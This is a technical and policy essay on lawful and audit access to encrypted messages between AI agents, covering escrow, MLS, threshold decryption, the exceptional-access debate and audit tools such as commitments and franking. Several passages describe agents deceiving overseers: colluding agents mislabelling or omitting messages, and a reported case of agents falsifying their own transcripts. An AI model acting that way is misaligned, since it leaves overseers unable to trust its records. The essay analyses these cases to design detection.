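The main technical objection, made by a coalition of civil-society groups, companies and security researchers in the *Open Letter to GCHQ* (2019), is that the service would have to secretly add a new key to the conversation and change its software to mislead users about who was there. Everyone who used the app would receive the altered software, so a mistake in it could expose people who were not under investigation. Landau (2018), in *Exceptional Access*, made the same point about the list of participants. She also rejected Levy and Robinson's claim that "you don't even have to touch the encryption",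 arguing that the service would have to change how the participants agree on keys, which would make the protocol more complicated and errors more likely.

In MLS, every member's software must process the change that adds a new member, or it can't decrypt later messages. The deception would therefore take place in the software on the target's phone, which would process the addition of the police without showing it to the user.

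With agents, the newcomer may need to be hidden only from the software. The purchasing agent's operator chooses its own encryption library and can set it to end any session that gains a third member. A person might overlook a notice that someone has joined, but a program can check the member list every time. A company that writes its own chat app can make the app misreport that list, but the broker can't do this because it supplies neither agent's software. To add a hidden reader, the authorities would need to alter the library, which its users can inspect if it is open source, or get help from one of the operators. An operator willing to help could hand over its log instead.

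A false identity would be harder for an agent to spot. Beurdouche and colleagues warn that a compromised identity service could approve an attacker's key as another of a user's devices, so the attacker would appear on the list under a familiar name. A supplier may run dozens of copies of its sales agent, so a purchasing agent might see nothing odd about another copy joining from the same company. The attack would work best in large groups whose members come and go. The defence is to publish every key the identity service approves, so the supplier can look for keys it never created. An agent that expects exactly one counterpart is also safe, whatever name the newcomer uses.

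### A key in three pieces

The police needed components from both escrow agents to recover a Clipper key, so they could not have recovered it if either agent had lost its component. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret among any number of holders so that any group of a chosen size can recover it.

To let any two of three holders recover a secret, the scheme uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The person splitting it picks a random slope, here 5, and uses the line

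f(x) = 7 + 5x mod 11

where "mod 11" means taking the remainder after dividing by 11. The secret is the line's value at x = 0. The three holders receive its values at 1, 2 and 3:

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 5 = 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 + 10 = 17 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 + 15 = 22 | 0 |

Holders 1 and 2 can see that the line rises from 1 to 6 in one step, so its slope is 5. Going back one step from holder 1's share gives 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 mod 11. Holders 1 and 3 get the same answer because the line goes from 1 to 0 in two steps. That is a change of −1, or 10 mod 11, which is also 5 per step.

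Holder 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 1 at x = 1. If the slope were 4, the secret would be 8, and if it were 6, the secret would be 6. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, so a single share reveals nothing about the secret. Real systems use the same method with numbers hundreds of bits long.

For the brake-cable deal, the bicycle maker's auditor, the supplier's auditor and an independent arbitrator could each hold a share of an escrow key. Neither company's auditor could read the messages alone, but if one auditor refused to cooperate or lost its share, the other two holders could still read them. The key also opens past messages, provided the agents encrypted them for it and somebody kept the ciphertext.

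Splitting a key between two holders stops either from using it alone, but once they combine their shares to check one disputed offer, whoever combined them has the whole key and can read everything else it opens. The holders can avoid this by never putting the key together. Suppose the escrow secret is 13, split into 6 and 7, and the purchasing agent used the Diffie–Hellman numbers from earlier, sending the public value 16 to arrive at the shared key 3. The first holder raises 16 to the power 6, divides by 23 and gets the remainder 4. The second does the same with the power 7 and gets 18. They multiply the results to get 72, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23, and 3 is the key to that one message. Neither holder has learned the other's share, and both know which message they opened. This method is called threshold decryption, and some versions let any two of three holders open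 a message.

### An agreed audit or a secret one

The table compares the designs. For the split key, it assumes three holders, any two of whom can recover the key.

| Design | Who can read | Which messages | Who notices | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper-style escrow | An agency that gets both components | Any that somebody recorded | The escrow agents | With one device's key, all its recorded calls |
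| Visible MLS member | The auditor | Those sent while it is a member | Every member | With the auditor's group secrets, that group's messages until the keys change |
| Silent member | The agency that the service adds | Those sent after it joins | The service, and anyone whose software shows the true list | With the agency's keys, one chat; with the means of adding members, any chat |
| Split escrow key | Any two holders | Any encrypted for the key that somebody stored | The holders who take part | With one share, nothing; with the whole key, everything encrypted for it |

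Adding the auditor as a visible member suits an audit that both companies have agreed to and that takes place while their agents are negotiating. Both companies can see when the auditor is present, and its access ends when they remove it. This method is poorly suited to a covert investigation because the companies under investigation could see the investigator and remove it.

If the companies want someone to read messages only when there is a dispute, a split key is better, because nobody has to read the routine ones. Each operator could encrypt its own log with the public key instead of attaching anything to the messages, and the three holders would each hold part of the private key. The auditor would then depend on the operators to log everything.

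Clipper-style escrow and the silent member were both designed for covert investigations. Of the two, only escrow can decrypt messages recorded earlier. Both fail if the targets replace the software, which is easier for a company that runs its own agents than for someone who uses a chat app. A split key can also serve a covert investigation if its holders are independent of the companies. If two of the three holders were government agencies, they could together decrypt the brake-cable negotiation without telling the bicycle maker, the supplier or the third holder.

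## The dispute over government access to encrypted messages

For more than thirty years, governments have asked technology companies to keep encrypted messages readable for investigators with a warrant, and most cryptographers have said that nobody can do this safely. The dispute has been about people's calls, chats and backups. Agents are different because the companies that run them already have the plaintext and could easily keep it. Requiring these companies to keep records would give investigators most of what they want from agents, which weakens the case for exceptional access.

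### Warrants that yield nothing

Governments complain that encryption defeats lawful searches. Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for its iCloud storage service, keeps the encryption keys on the user's own devices, so Apple can't decrypt the contents of the account even if a judge orders it to hand them over. In Martin's *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026), a British government spokesperson points out that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and argues that "the online world is no different". Governments mainly cite terrorism, child abuse and organised crime. The European Commission estimates that around 70% of popular chat platforms have end-to-end encryption and says that this encryption increasingly keeps the police from critical evidence.

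There is little reliable evidence of how often encryption blocks investigators. In 1992 the FBI warned that within three years they would be able to understand no more than 40% of wiretaps. *Keys Under Doormats* (Neumann et al., 2015), a critique of exceptional access by 15 computer scientists and security experts, notes that surveillance became much more effective instead. The FBI later said it had failed to unlock nearly 7,800 phones in a single year, but the Washington Post reported in 2018 that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Even the lower estimate represents many investigations, so the problem is real, but governments have exaggerated it.

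Some supporters of access have proposed limits on it. Levy and Robinson, the GCHQ officials who suggested adding the police to chats as a silent participant, set out six principles in the same 2018 essay. They accepted that governments can't expect access every time and said they should seek it only when it is legally authorised and the least intrusive option. Access should not give governments unfettered reach into users' data or fundamentally change the trust between a service and its users. They also wanted investigators to adapt to new technology and authorities to be open about how access works. The civil-society groups and companies that replied in 2019 thought the silent participant broke the principle about trust, because the service would be deceiving its own users.

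*Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019), by the Carnegie Endowment's Encryption Working Group, set aside messages in transit and identified data stored on phones that the police had already seized as the most promising subject for discussion. The group included former US security officials as well as critics of exceptional access such as Susan Landau and Ronald Rivest. It said that any method should open only the phone in question, work without a master key, and leave a trail for auditors, but it did not endorse a particular design. Limiting access to seized phones is appealing because the police need physical possession of each phone and so can't secretly search large numbers of them.

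Agents' messages fit the Carnegie approach well. In the brake-cable deal, a warrant served on the broker would produce only ciphertext, but one served on the procurement company would produce the log, if the company had kept one. The log is stored data, and the company can decrypt it without any new technology. The likely offences are also different, and a competition authority investigating price-fixing, or a fraud investigator, usually wants to know what a known company did and can approach that company. Access is difficult when the operator is itself a suspect and would destroy the log, or when a criminal runs agents privately and never kept one.

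### Complexity, concentrated targets and jurisdiction

Neumann and colleagues did not object to lawful surveillance, but they argued that almost any design for building access into encrypted systems would make everybody less secure.

One objection to government access is that somebody would have to keep a key to past messages, so engineers would have to give up forward secrecy, in which keys are deleted after use. For AI agents, overseers can read the operator's log instead. This requires no change to the encryption protocol, and each company can decide how to protect its own records.

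Neumann and colleagues also warned that new features interact with old ones in ways that nobody foresees, and that hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build and test access features. These features would be harder to test because investigators would mostly use them in secret. This objection is at least as strong for agents, whose encryption software is new and changes monthly. Chapman found that even a simple expiry rule in the draft for encrypting A2A messages had a bug. An access feature for MLS would have to work correctly every time an agent joined or left a group.

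The keys would also attract thieves. Security engineers normally keep very valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but Neumann and colleagues pointed out that the police want access quickly, which makes both precautions impractical. A stolen key to a trading platform for agents would expose the prices, discounts and production plans of every company that used it, whereas a stolen key to a chat service would mostly expose conversations between individuals, few of them worth money. The risk of theft therefore seems to be a stronger objection to government access when the messages are between agents. The likely thieves include states that spy on behalf of their own industries.

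Neumann and colleagues thought jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle. If Britain can demand access to an American company's messages, so can China, and someone has to decide which governments should get it. Suppose the bicycle maker is Dutch, the supplier is Taiwanese and the broker is American. All three governments could claim a right to read the negotiation, and the supplier's government might have an interest in learning that the bicycle maker would pay €1.85. If each operator keeps its own records, the Dutch authorities would request them from the Dutch side and the Taiwanese authorities from the Taiwanese side. Some conflicts would remain, because the procurement company may store its logs in a fourth country, but no government would need a key to everyone's traffic.

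Neumann and colleagues asked anyone who wanted a new law to publish concrete technical requirements first, so that others could look for weaknesses. Governments have seldom done so for chat apps. Such requirements would be fairly easy to write for agents, at least for record-keeping. A rule could require each operator to keep signed copies of all messages for five years, encrypted with a key the operator controls, and to produce them in response to a court order. Engineers could then estimate the cost and look for flaws.

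### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

US law already requires phone companies to build wiretap access into their networks. Critics of exceptional access often cite Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese state, as proof that such systems are dangerous. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the group had broken into several US telecoms companies, including AT&T and Verizon, and might have had access for months to the systems the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps.

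The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed part of this in a joint statement on 13 November 2024. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests" under court orders. The two agencies did not claim that the hackers had entered through the wiretap systems or used them to listen to calls. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries said the group usually got in through publicly known flaws in routers and other network equipment.

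Salt Typhoon is therefore good evidence that spies value information about whom the police are watching, and that large phone companies can fail to protect it. It is weaker evidence that the wiretap requirement let the hackers in. Neumann and colleagues mention an earlier case in which Chinese agents broke into Google and looked at its database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out which of their own people the US had discovered.

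An older case from Greece supports the critics more directly, because the intruders used the access feature itself. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) describes how, in 2004 and 2005, they secretly activated the wiretapping functions built into Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone had not bought the software for managing these functions, so it could not see the taps.

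If a broker had a wiretap function for agents' messages, an intruder could use it to read offers or find out which companies were under investigation. A cartel that learned it was under investigation could delete its logs before anyone asked for them. After the Salt Typhoon hacks, CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, because it would protect their messages even if the phone companies remained compromised. Companies whose agents trade through a broker could reasonably follow the same advice.

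### Scanning before encryption

With client-side scanning, software on the user's device checks content before encryption or after decryption and reports anything suspicious. Supporters argue that this leaves the encryption intact. Apple announced such a system in August 2021. Before a photo was uploaded to iCloud, the system would compare it with a list of known child abuse images. Apple postponed the plan a month later and abandoned it in December 2022.

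In *Bugs in Our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) argued that scanning of this kind amounts to bulk interception spread across everybody's devices. Their main concern was that the software looks for whatever is on the list. A government could require a company to add political images, and users could not check because the list consists of digital fingerprints. They also argued that criminals could alter images to avoid a match and that pranksters could create innocent images that produced one. Researchers extracted Apple's matching program from its software and made such false matches within weeks of the announcement.

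A company can already scan its own agents' messages for passwords or forbidden terms, and few people would object, since the company chooses what to look for and receives the reports. A government scanner would use a secret list and report to someone outside the company. The objection that scanning intrudes on personal devices is weaker for a purchasing agent, which doesn't hold personal material such as family photos. But the operator controls the machine and can remove a scanner more easily than most phone users could, so a mandate would mainly affect companies that follow the law.

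False alarms would be a problem too. Suppose a platform's agents exchange 10 million messages a day, and 10 of them arrange an illegal deal. A scanner that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others produces about 10,000 false alarms, so about one report in a thousand is correct. Scanning for known images can be much more accurate, but it relies on a list of the images' fingerprints, and no such list exists for price-fixing. A scanner would have to judge what the agents meant, and the leaking agent that Pandey and colleagues built shows that a message may not reveal this at all.

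### The internet engineers' position

The IETF has addressed government access three times in its numbered documents, called RFCs. In RFC 1984, published in 1996, its leaders opposed mandatory key escrow, export controls and limits on key length. They argued that trade on the internet needed strong encryption, which these policies would weaken everywhere.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) declined in RFC 2804 (2000) to consider wiretapping requirements when designing standards. It argued that laws differ too much between countries and that wiretap features would make protocols more complex and less secure. It explicitly took no moral position on wiretapping and asked anyone who built such features to describe them openly. Its definition of wiretapping applies only when neither the sender nor any recipient knows that a third party is receiving the message. The definition would therefore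 exclude an auditor who joins an agents' MLS group as a visible member and an operator that copies its own agent's messages.

Farrell and Tschofenig (2014) wrote RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of US and British surveillance. It commits the IETF to designing protocols that make mass surveillance harder where possible. "Attack" is a technical term that applies regardless of why the traffic is collected. RFC 7258 also accepts that operators need to manage their networks and that protocols should not make this impossible.

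These policies apply to MLS, and would apply to SLIM or Chapman's draft if the IETF adopted either. They don't bind the Agentic AI Foundation, which could add an access feature to A2A or MCP if its members wanted one. But the foundation could not easily add such a feature to MLS, and companies could still send MLS-encrypted content inside A2A messages.

### Britain and Apple

Section 253 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government order a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. These orders, called technical capability notices, are usually secret. Newspapers reported in February 2025 that Apple had received one. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British users that month and challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance.

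In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October, the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026, according to the judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026).

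On 19 November 2026 those three judges confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Martin reports that they rejected the argument that admitting this would damage national security, because adversaries would learn nothing they couldn't find elsewhere. The judges did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and the parties expect a hearing on that in the first half of 2027. The contents of the notice remain secret, and people outside Britain could still turn on Advanced Data Protection as of 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community.

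The Act could apply to agents. Its definition of a communication includes signals "between things", and its definition of a telecommunications operator is broad enough to cover a broker that serves British customers. However, the section lists removing protection only where the operator, or somebody acting on its behalf, applied it. If the purchasing agent encrypts its offer before sending it to the broker, the government would have trouble using this power to make the broker decrypt it. The same applies to a cloud host storing logs that its customer has already encrypted. The government might instead treat the company that runs the agent as an operator, but that company already has the plaintext.

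### The EU's child abuse regulation and encryption roadmap

Since 2022, the EU has been negotiating a regulation (called "Chat Control" by its critics) on child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's original proposal would have allowed orders to scan encrypted messages. Negotiators have provisionally excluded encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an anoni.net digest. In the meantime, a temporary regulation lets services scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028. It exempts end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

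The permanent law may not include the exemption. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Ireland, which chairs the talks among governments, has proposed removing the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The proposal appears in a document leaked on 1 December. The German Bar Association warns that the change could permit scanning on users' devices before encryption. It would give services that want to scan a stronger legal argument for doing so, but would not require any service to scan.

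Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the European Parliament wants detection only against specific suspects and with a judge's approval, while the Council and the Commission disagree. At least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and attempts to groom children, according to a leaked German cable described in the longer Chinese edition of the anoni.net digest, *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026). Nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning in a letter publicised by the campaigner Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December, and negotiators hope to finish on 8 December, although Reuter considers that far from certain.

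Agents that negotiate with each other may fall outside much of this law. The 2022 proposal covers "interpersonal" communications services, which EU telecoms law defines as services for exchanges between persons. The telecoms law's preamble includes messages involving companies if a person acts for them or takes part on at least one side. Two agents negotiating without supervision might not qualify, though a court could decide that the employee who set up the agent was acting for the company. A broker that stores files might also count as a hosting service, which the proposal covers separately.

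The European Commission is also working on a "technology roadmap" for lawful access to encrypted data, which it promised to present in 2026 (European Commission, 2025). In April 2026 it still described the roadmap as a future project. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, found no sign in the Commission's 2025 plans of a law that would require anyone to break encryption. EFF and more than 80 other signatories nevertheless asked the Commission to change course, and EFF argues that no technical means of access to end-to-end encrypted messages can preserve their security. For agents, that claim is too broad if it covers a visible auditor or an operator's own log, but it is fairly accurate for the covert methods.

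The Canadian government's access bill of June 2025, Bill C-2, was broader than either law. It applied to any service that creates, stores, processes or transmits information electronically for people in Canada, which would include a broker, a cloud host and a model provider. The bill let the government require selected providers to develop technical capabilities for access, but they would not have to introduce a "systemic vulnerability" into their encryption. The bill's effect on encrypted messages would depend largely on whether an escrow key counted as such a vulnerability. A legislature that copied the bill's broad definition of a service could bring agents' messages under an access law without mentioning agents.

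### Where agents differ from people

Opponents of access argue that people who fear being overheard stop speaking freely. An agent has no private life and loses nothing when somebody reads its messages, so the case for access to routine business traffic is stronger. But its principal may lose a great deal. A personal assistant that books a clinic appointment or negotiates a divorce settlement handles information as private as that in its principal's own chats, so the case for access to its messages is no stronger than for a person's. Even the brake-cable negotiation includes employees' names. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights objected to weakening encryption for all users in order to reach a few, and a rule for agents could likewise weaken protection for all their principals.

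An operator can lawfully inspect its own agent in most circumstances, whereas a phone company can't listen to its customers' calls at will. This is a reason to give auditors and courts access through the operator rather than build a separate way in. Levy and Robinson's test is whether access is the least intrusive way to proceed. If investigators can order the procurement company to produce 14 messages, a key that opens the whole platform fails that test. The key would pass only if the investigation had to stay secret from both operators, and such cases are probably a small share of those involving companies.

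A law that required people to record all their conversations would be intolerable, but many companies already have to keep business records, and an agent can easily record everything. If companies had to keep their agents' messages, investigators would have a copy even if the agents had deleted their keys, which again makes exceptional access less necessary. Investigators could check one company's log against the other's, though this wouldn't be reliable if both were cheating.

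AI has also made it cheap to read messages in bulk. If each of the platform's 10 million daily messages has 200 tokens, and a model charges $1 per million tokens, the model could read a day's traffic for $2,000. People who spent ten seconds on each message would need about 28,000 hours. The low cost makes targeted access more useful, because an authority that has lawfully obtained a large log can afford to read it. It is also a strong argument against giving a government a general key to agents' messages, because cost would no longer prevent the government from reading all of them, and only the law would keep a single investigation from expanding into mass surveillance.

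Finally, operators can remove an access feature from open-source software. Levy and Robinson argued that criminals would not simply abandon a service once they knew the authorities could gain access. This may be true of people, who stay on an app because their friends use it and may not understand the alternatives. But two companies that want to fix prices need only install a different encryption library at each end, and an AI model could write the change for them. A broker could refuse messages that lack the access feature, but the agents could get around that by encrypting their text first, as they could with escrow. Companies that rent agents from a large vendor would find this harder, since the vendor controls the software. A mandate would therefore work best against companies that rent ordinary agents and don't plan to hide anything, and those companies are also the most likely to hand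 over their logs when a court asks.

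## Checking messages without general reading access

An operator that hands over its whole log reveals far more than most audits need. An auditor checking that the purchasing agent never offered more than €1.85 a cable does not need delivery dates, employees' names or stock figures. Several methods let an overseer get the answer to a specific question, or read a single message, while the rest of the traffic stays private. Most of them work only if the operator or agent supplies honest input.

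### A readable header on an encrypted message

The simplest method leaves a short description of each message unencrypted. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend attaching a human-readable form whenever one agent hands work to another. The form gives the objective, the sending and receiving agents, the delegated task and the relevant context, so a reviewer can follow the work without opening the messages. They propose it for agents that a single organisation runs.

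Two companies could add such a header to end-to-end encrypted messages. The purchasing agent would encrypt its €1.62 offer and add the header "brake cables, price offer". Most modern encryption methods can bind a readable header to the ciphertext. If the broker then changes "price offer" to "delivery query", decryption fails and the sales agent can detect the tampering.

*From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) notes that carriers can already see every message's metadata, including its direction. In ACN, an agent protocol described in *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), the envelope also gives the content's encoding but not the message's purpose. Knowing the purpose would help an overseer, but it would also help a broker that serves the supplier's competitors. The companies can hide it from the broker by putting it in a header that they encrypt separately with the overseer's public key. The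 overseer can then read the headers but not the offers, and the broker can read neither.

The header may be false. Two agents fixing prices can label every message "delivery query", and the encryption proves only that nobody has changed the label since. An honest recipient would notice the mismatch and could report it, but a recipient who is part of the scheme would not report it. An overseer who can open some messages can check a random sample against their headers. If the agents mislabel 1% of their messages, a sample of 300 will include at least one mislabeled message about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If they mislabel one message in a million, a sample of that size will almost certainly include none.

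### Sealed records

Spot checks work only if the operator produces the real message, not one written for the occasion. A commitment, a short value that fixes a message without revealing it, makes this possible. When the purchasing agent sends a message m, it also picks a random number r and computes

C = H(r, m)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The agent gives C to the auditor at once and keeps r and m. If the auditor later asks for the message, the operator hands over both values, and the auditor checks that they produce C.

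*Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) defines the two properties that a commitment C needs. It must be hiding: no feasible computation can distinguish C from a random string of the same length. It must also be binding: nobody can feasibly find a different message that fits the same C. The operator therefore can't change an offer of €1.62 to €1.72 a year later.

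Without the random number r, a rival could find the price by guessing. Suppose an offer can be any price from €0.01 to €100.00, which gives 10,000 possibilities, and the agent publishes a plain hash of "1.62". A rival can hash "0.01", "0.02" and so on, and will find a match on the 162nd attempt. A laptop can try all 10,000 in a fraction of a second. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, has noted that a laptop can hash all one billion possible Social Security numbers during a coffee break. If r has 256 random bits, the rival would have to combine each price with 2²⁵⁶ possible values of r, which is too many to try. AgentMesh's content hash doesn't include a random value.

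An operator can also hide the parts of a message separately. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, set out an internet standard in which the issuer signs a document that contains hashes in place of some values. Each hash is made with its own random "salt". IETF's *SD-JWT* (2025), an earlier draft, explains that the salt stops people from guessing the hidden values. If the supplier signed its quotes this way, it could give an auditor the price and date, with their salts, but not the customer's name. The auditor would hash each value with its salt and check that the result appears in the signed document.

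A SHA-256 commitment takes up only 32 bytes per message, but the operator also has to store the messages and random numbers, because without them the auditor can only prove that a message existed. If the operator refuses to open a commitment, the auditor will know that it is withholding something. However, the auditor can't tell from the commitments whether the operator never committed to a message or committed to a false one.

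### Letting the recipient prove what it received

If one company misbehaves, the other may want to report it. Message franking lets the recipient of an encrypted message prove its content to the carrier. Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations Technical Whitepaper* (2016) describes a version for reporting abusive messages. With the broker in Facebook's place, it would work like this:

1. The sales agent picks a random 256-bit value N, adds it to its message, and computes T = HMAC(N, M), where M is the message with N included. It encrypts M and sends T alongside.
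2. The broker computes a stamp, R = HMAC(K, T ‖ context), with a key K that only the broker holds. The context includes the sender, the recipient and the time. The broker forwards the ciphertext, T and R.
3. The purchasing agent decrypts M, recomputes T, and discards the message if the two values differ.
4. To report the message, the purchasing agent gives the broker M, N, R and the context. The broker recomputes T and then R, and accepts the report if R matches.

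T is a commitment, so the broker can stamp it without learning the message. The purchasing agent can't invent an offer because it can't forge the stamp. *Outside Looking In* (2022) argues that franking doesn't break end-to-end encryption, because a participant in the conversation chooses to reveal the message.

Only someone with K can check a stamp. Facebook wanted it that way so that outsiders could not use a leaked chat as cryptographic proof. The bicycle maker would probably prefer a proof that works in court, so an ordinary signature is better for offers and orders. If the companies used franking anyway, the broker would have to keep its old keys for as long as a dispute could arise, whereas Facebook replaces K periodically.

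The companies may also not want the broker to judge their disputes. *Third-Party Moderation of Abuse Reports* (Gregoire, Schell and Eskandarian, 2026) develops versions in which separate moderators check the reports and users can choose among several moderators. The simplest scheme requires no more work from users than the one WhatsApp and Messenger use, but it requires more from the servers. An auditor could act as the moderator for agents.

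Franking has failed in practice. Facebook encrypted pictures and other attachments with AES-GCM, a fast method that does not commit to a single plaintext, so one encrypted file can decrypt to two different pictures under two different keys. *Fast Message Franking* (Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, 2019) showed that a malicious user could exploit this to send an offensive picture that the recipient could not report. A dishonest supplier might try the same with an attached quote. Dodis and colleagues also built a safe method that needs only one SHA-256 computation.

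### Finding the messages that a report leaves out

A report can mislead even if every message in it is genuine. Suppose the sales agent offers €1.70 a cable and then adds that the price applies only to orders of 30,000 or more. If the procurement company reports the offer and its own agent's "Agreed" but leaves out the condition, the supplier seems to have broken a promise. Ordinary franking would not reveal the omission.

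Namavari and Ristenpart solve this by having the broker that carries the messages count how many each agent has sent and how many it has confirmed receiving. Every time an agent sends a message or confirms receiving one, the broker issues a stamp that includes the current counts.

| Event, in the order the broker sees it | Sales agent: sent, received | Purchasing agent: sent, received |
|---|---|---|
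| Sales agent sends "€1.70 a cable" | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Purchasing agent confirms the offer | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Sales agent sends "Only for 30,000 or more" | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Purchasing agent sends "Agreed" | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Sales agent confirms "Agreed" | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Purchasing agent confirms the condition | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

The sales agent had already sent two messages when it confirmed receiving "Agreed", so a report with only one of them is incomplete. The counts also help the procurement company. Its agent had confirmed receiving only one message when it agreed, so it apparently agreed before the condition arrived.

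The broker needs to store only four counters for a conversation between two agents, or 2n for a group of n. It must count honestly, and it can count only the confirmations it receives. A purchasing agent could read the condition, send "Agreed", and only then confirm the condition, so the stamps alone would not settle this dispute.

### Records anchored outside the operator's control

An operator that keeps its own list of commitments can change a message and its commitment together. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes storing the commitments on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company can rewrite. The July attack from OpenAI's systems, in which agents falsified some of their own transcripts, prompted the proposal.

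Posting every commitment separately would be expensive for a busy platform. The operator can instead combine them in a Merkle tree and post only the root. With four commitments, C1 to C4, the tree looks like this:

```
        root
       /    \
    H12      H34
    / \      / \
  C1   C2  C3   C4
```

Each value above the bottom row is the hash of the two below it. To prove that C3 was in the batch, the operator gives the auditor C4 and H12. The auditor hashes C3 with C4 to get H34, hashes H12 with H34, and compares the result with the posted root. Each proof requires two values for a batch of four commitments, and only 24 for a batch of 10 million.

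In Brömme's scheme, the operator captures an event, converts it to a standard form, hashes it, anchors the hash and issues a certificate for later checks. The standard form matters because "1.7" and "1.70" are the same price but have different hashes. An anchored hash proves that the record existed by the time the hash was anchored, but not when the agent wrote it. Records from agents that post at the same moment may also appear in the wrong order. Brömme therefore suggests a gateway that numbers the records and includes each record's hash in the next.

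A compromised logging program could suppress the real message and anchor a harmless substitute, and the auditor's check would still succeed. Brömme acknowledges this and recommends signed records and independent monitoring of the logging system. The paper contains no measurements of cost or security. Its sample records use plain SHA-512 hashes. If an operator put such hashes of short, predictable messages on a public blockchain, anyone could test guesses against them indefinitely, so the operator should add a random number to each message before hashing it.

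*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a bundle of evidence for each message that an auditor can check without contacting either company. A bundle can include proof of who sent the message, proof that a log contains it, a second party's signature on the state of the log, and proof that the sender had authority to act for its principal. A written policy determines which of these the auditor requires. If the policy requires proof of receipt, the bundle must include a receipt signed by the receiver, because a log entry shows only that somebody recorded the message.

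The prototype accepted 1,200 valid bundles from 300 invented healthcare cases and rejected all 17 faulty cases in the main test of bad evidence. The same administrators held the keys for both the log and its supposedly independent witness, so the test did not show what happens when parties with different interests run them. A valid bundle also doesn't show whether the agent made a sensible decision. Similarly, Reid and colleagues write that signing a record commits a company to its account of an action but doesn't prove that the action took place.

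### A program that reads the messages and reveals only the answer

The auditor may want to know, without reading the messages, whether any of them mentions a rival's prices. A program could read them and return "yes" or "no", but the companies need to know that it does nothing else. Some processors can run such a program in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to inspect. They can also provide an attestation, which is signed evidence of which program is running there.

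The two companies and the auditor would first agree on a program and publish its hash. When the program starts, the processor computes a hash of the loaded code. It signs this hash and a new public key for the program, using a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. Each company checks the signature, compares the hash with the agreed one, and encrypts its messages with the new public key. The program decrypts and searches the messages, sends its answer to the auditor, and deletes the messages.

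Apple and Meta already use this approach to run AI models on private data, although their services return the results to the user rather than to an auditor. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts a request only for servers that attest to running software listed in a public log, and Apple publishes that software so researchers can examine it. The servers delete the request after replying. Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in 2025. It lets an AI model on Meta's servers summarise a user's unread messages, and is designed so that Meta cannot read them.

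Protected hardware is the most flexible of these methods because the program works on plaintext at close to normal speed. The program can run a whole language model and assess a long negotiation in context. But the companies have to trust the chip's manufacturer and everyone with physical access to the machine.

That second assumption has proved weak. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted data passing between them. The processors always encrypted the same data at the same memory address in the same way, and the researchers used these repetitions to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can make an ordinary, fully readable machine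 look like a protected one. Intel and AMD say their protections aren't meant to withstand attacks like this, which require physical access. The researchers didn't attack Apple's servers, which use Apple's own chips.

A company that fears only remote hackers can probably accept this risk. The risk is more serious if the broker hosts the program on its own machines, because the broker then has physical access and is one of the parties the companies want to keep out. The companies should choose a host with no stake in the deal.

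Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is free of bugs or that it received all the messages. The supplier could leave out the incriminating ones. If the agents gave the auditor a commitment to each message when they sent it, the program can detect omissions by checking that it has a message for every commitment. Running the logging program itself on protected hardware would also make false records harder to create.

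### Proving a statement about hidden messages

With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator can convince an auditor that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The auditor doesn't have to trust the operator's hardware.

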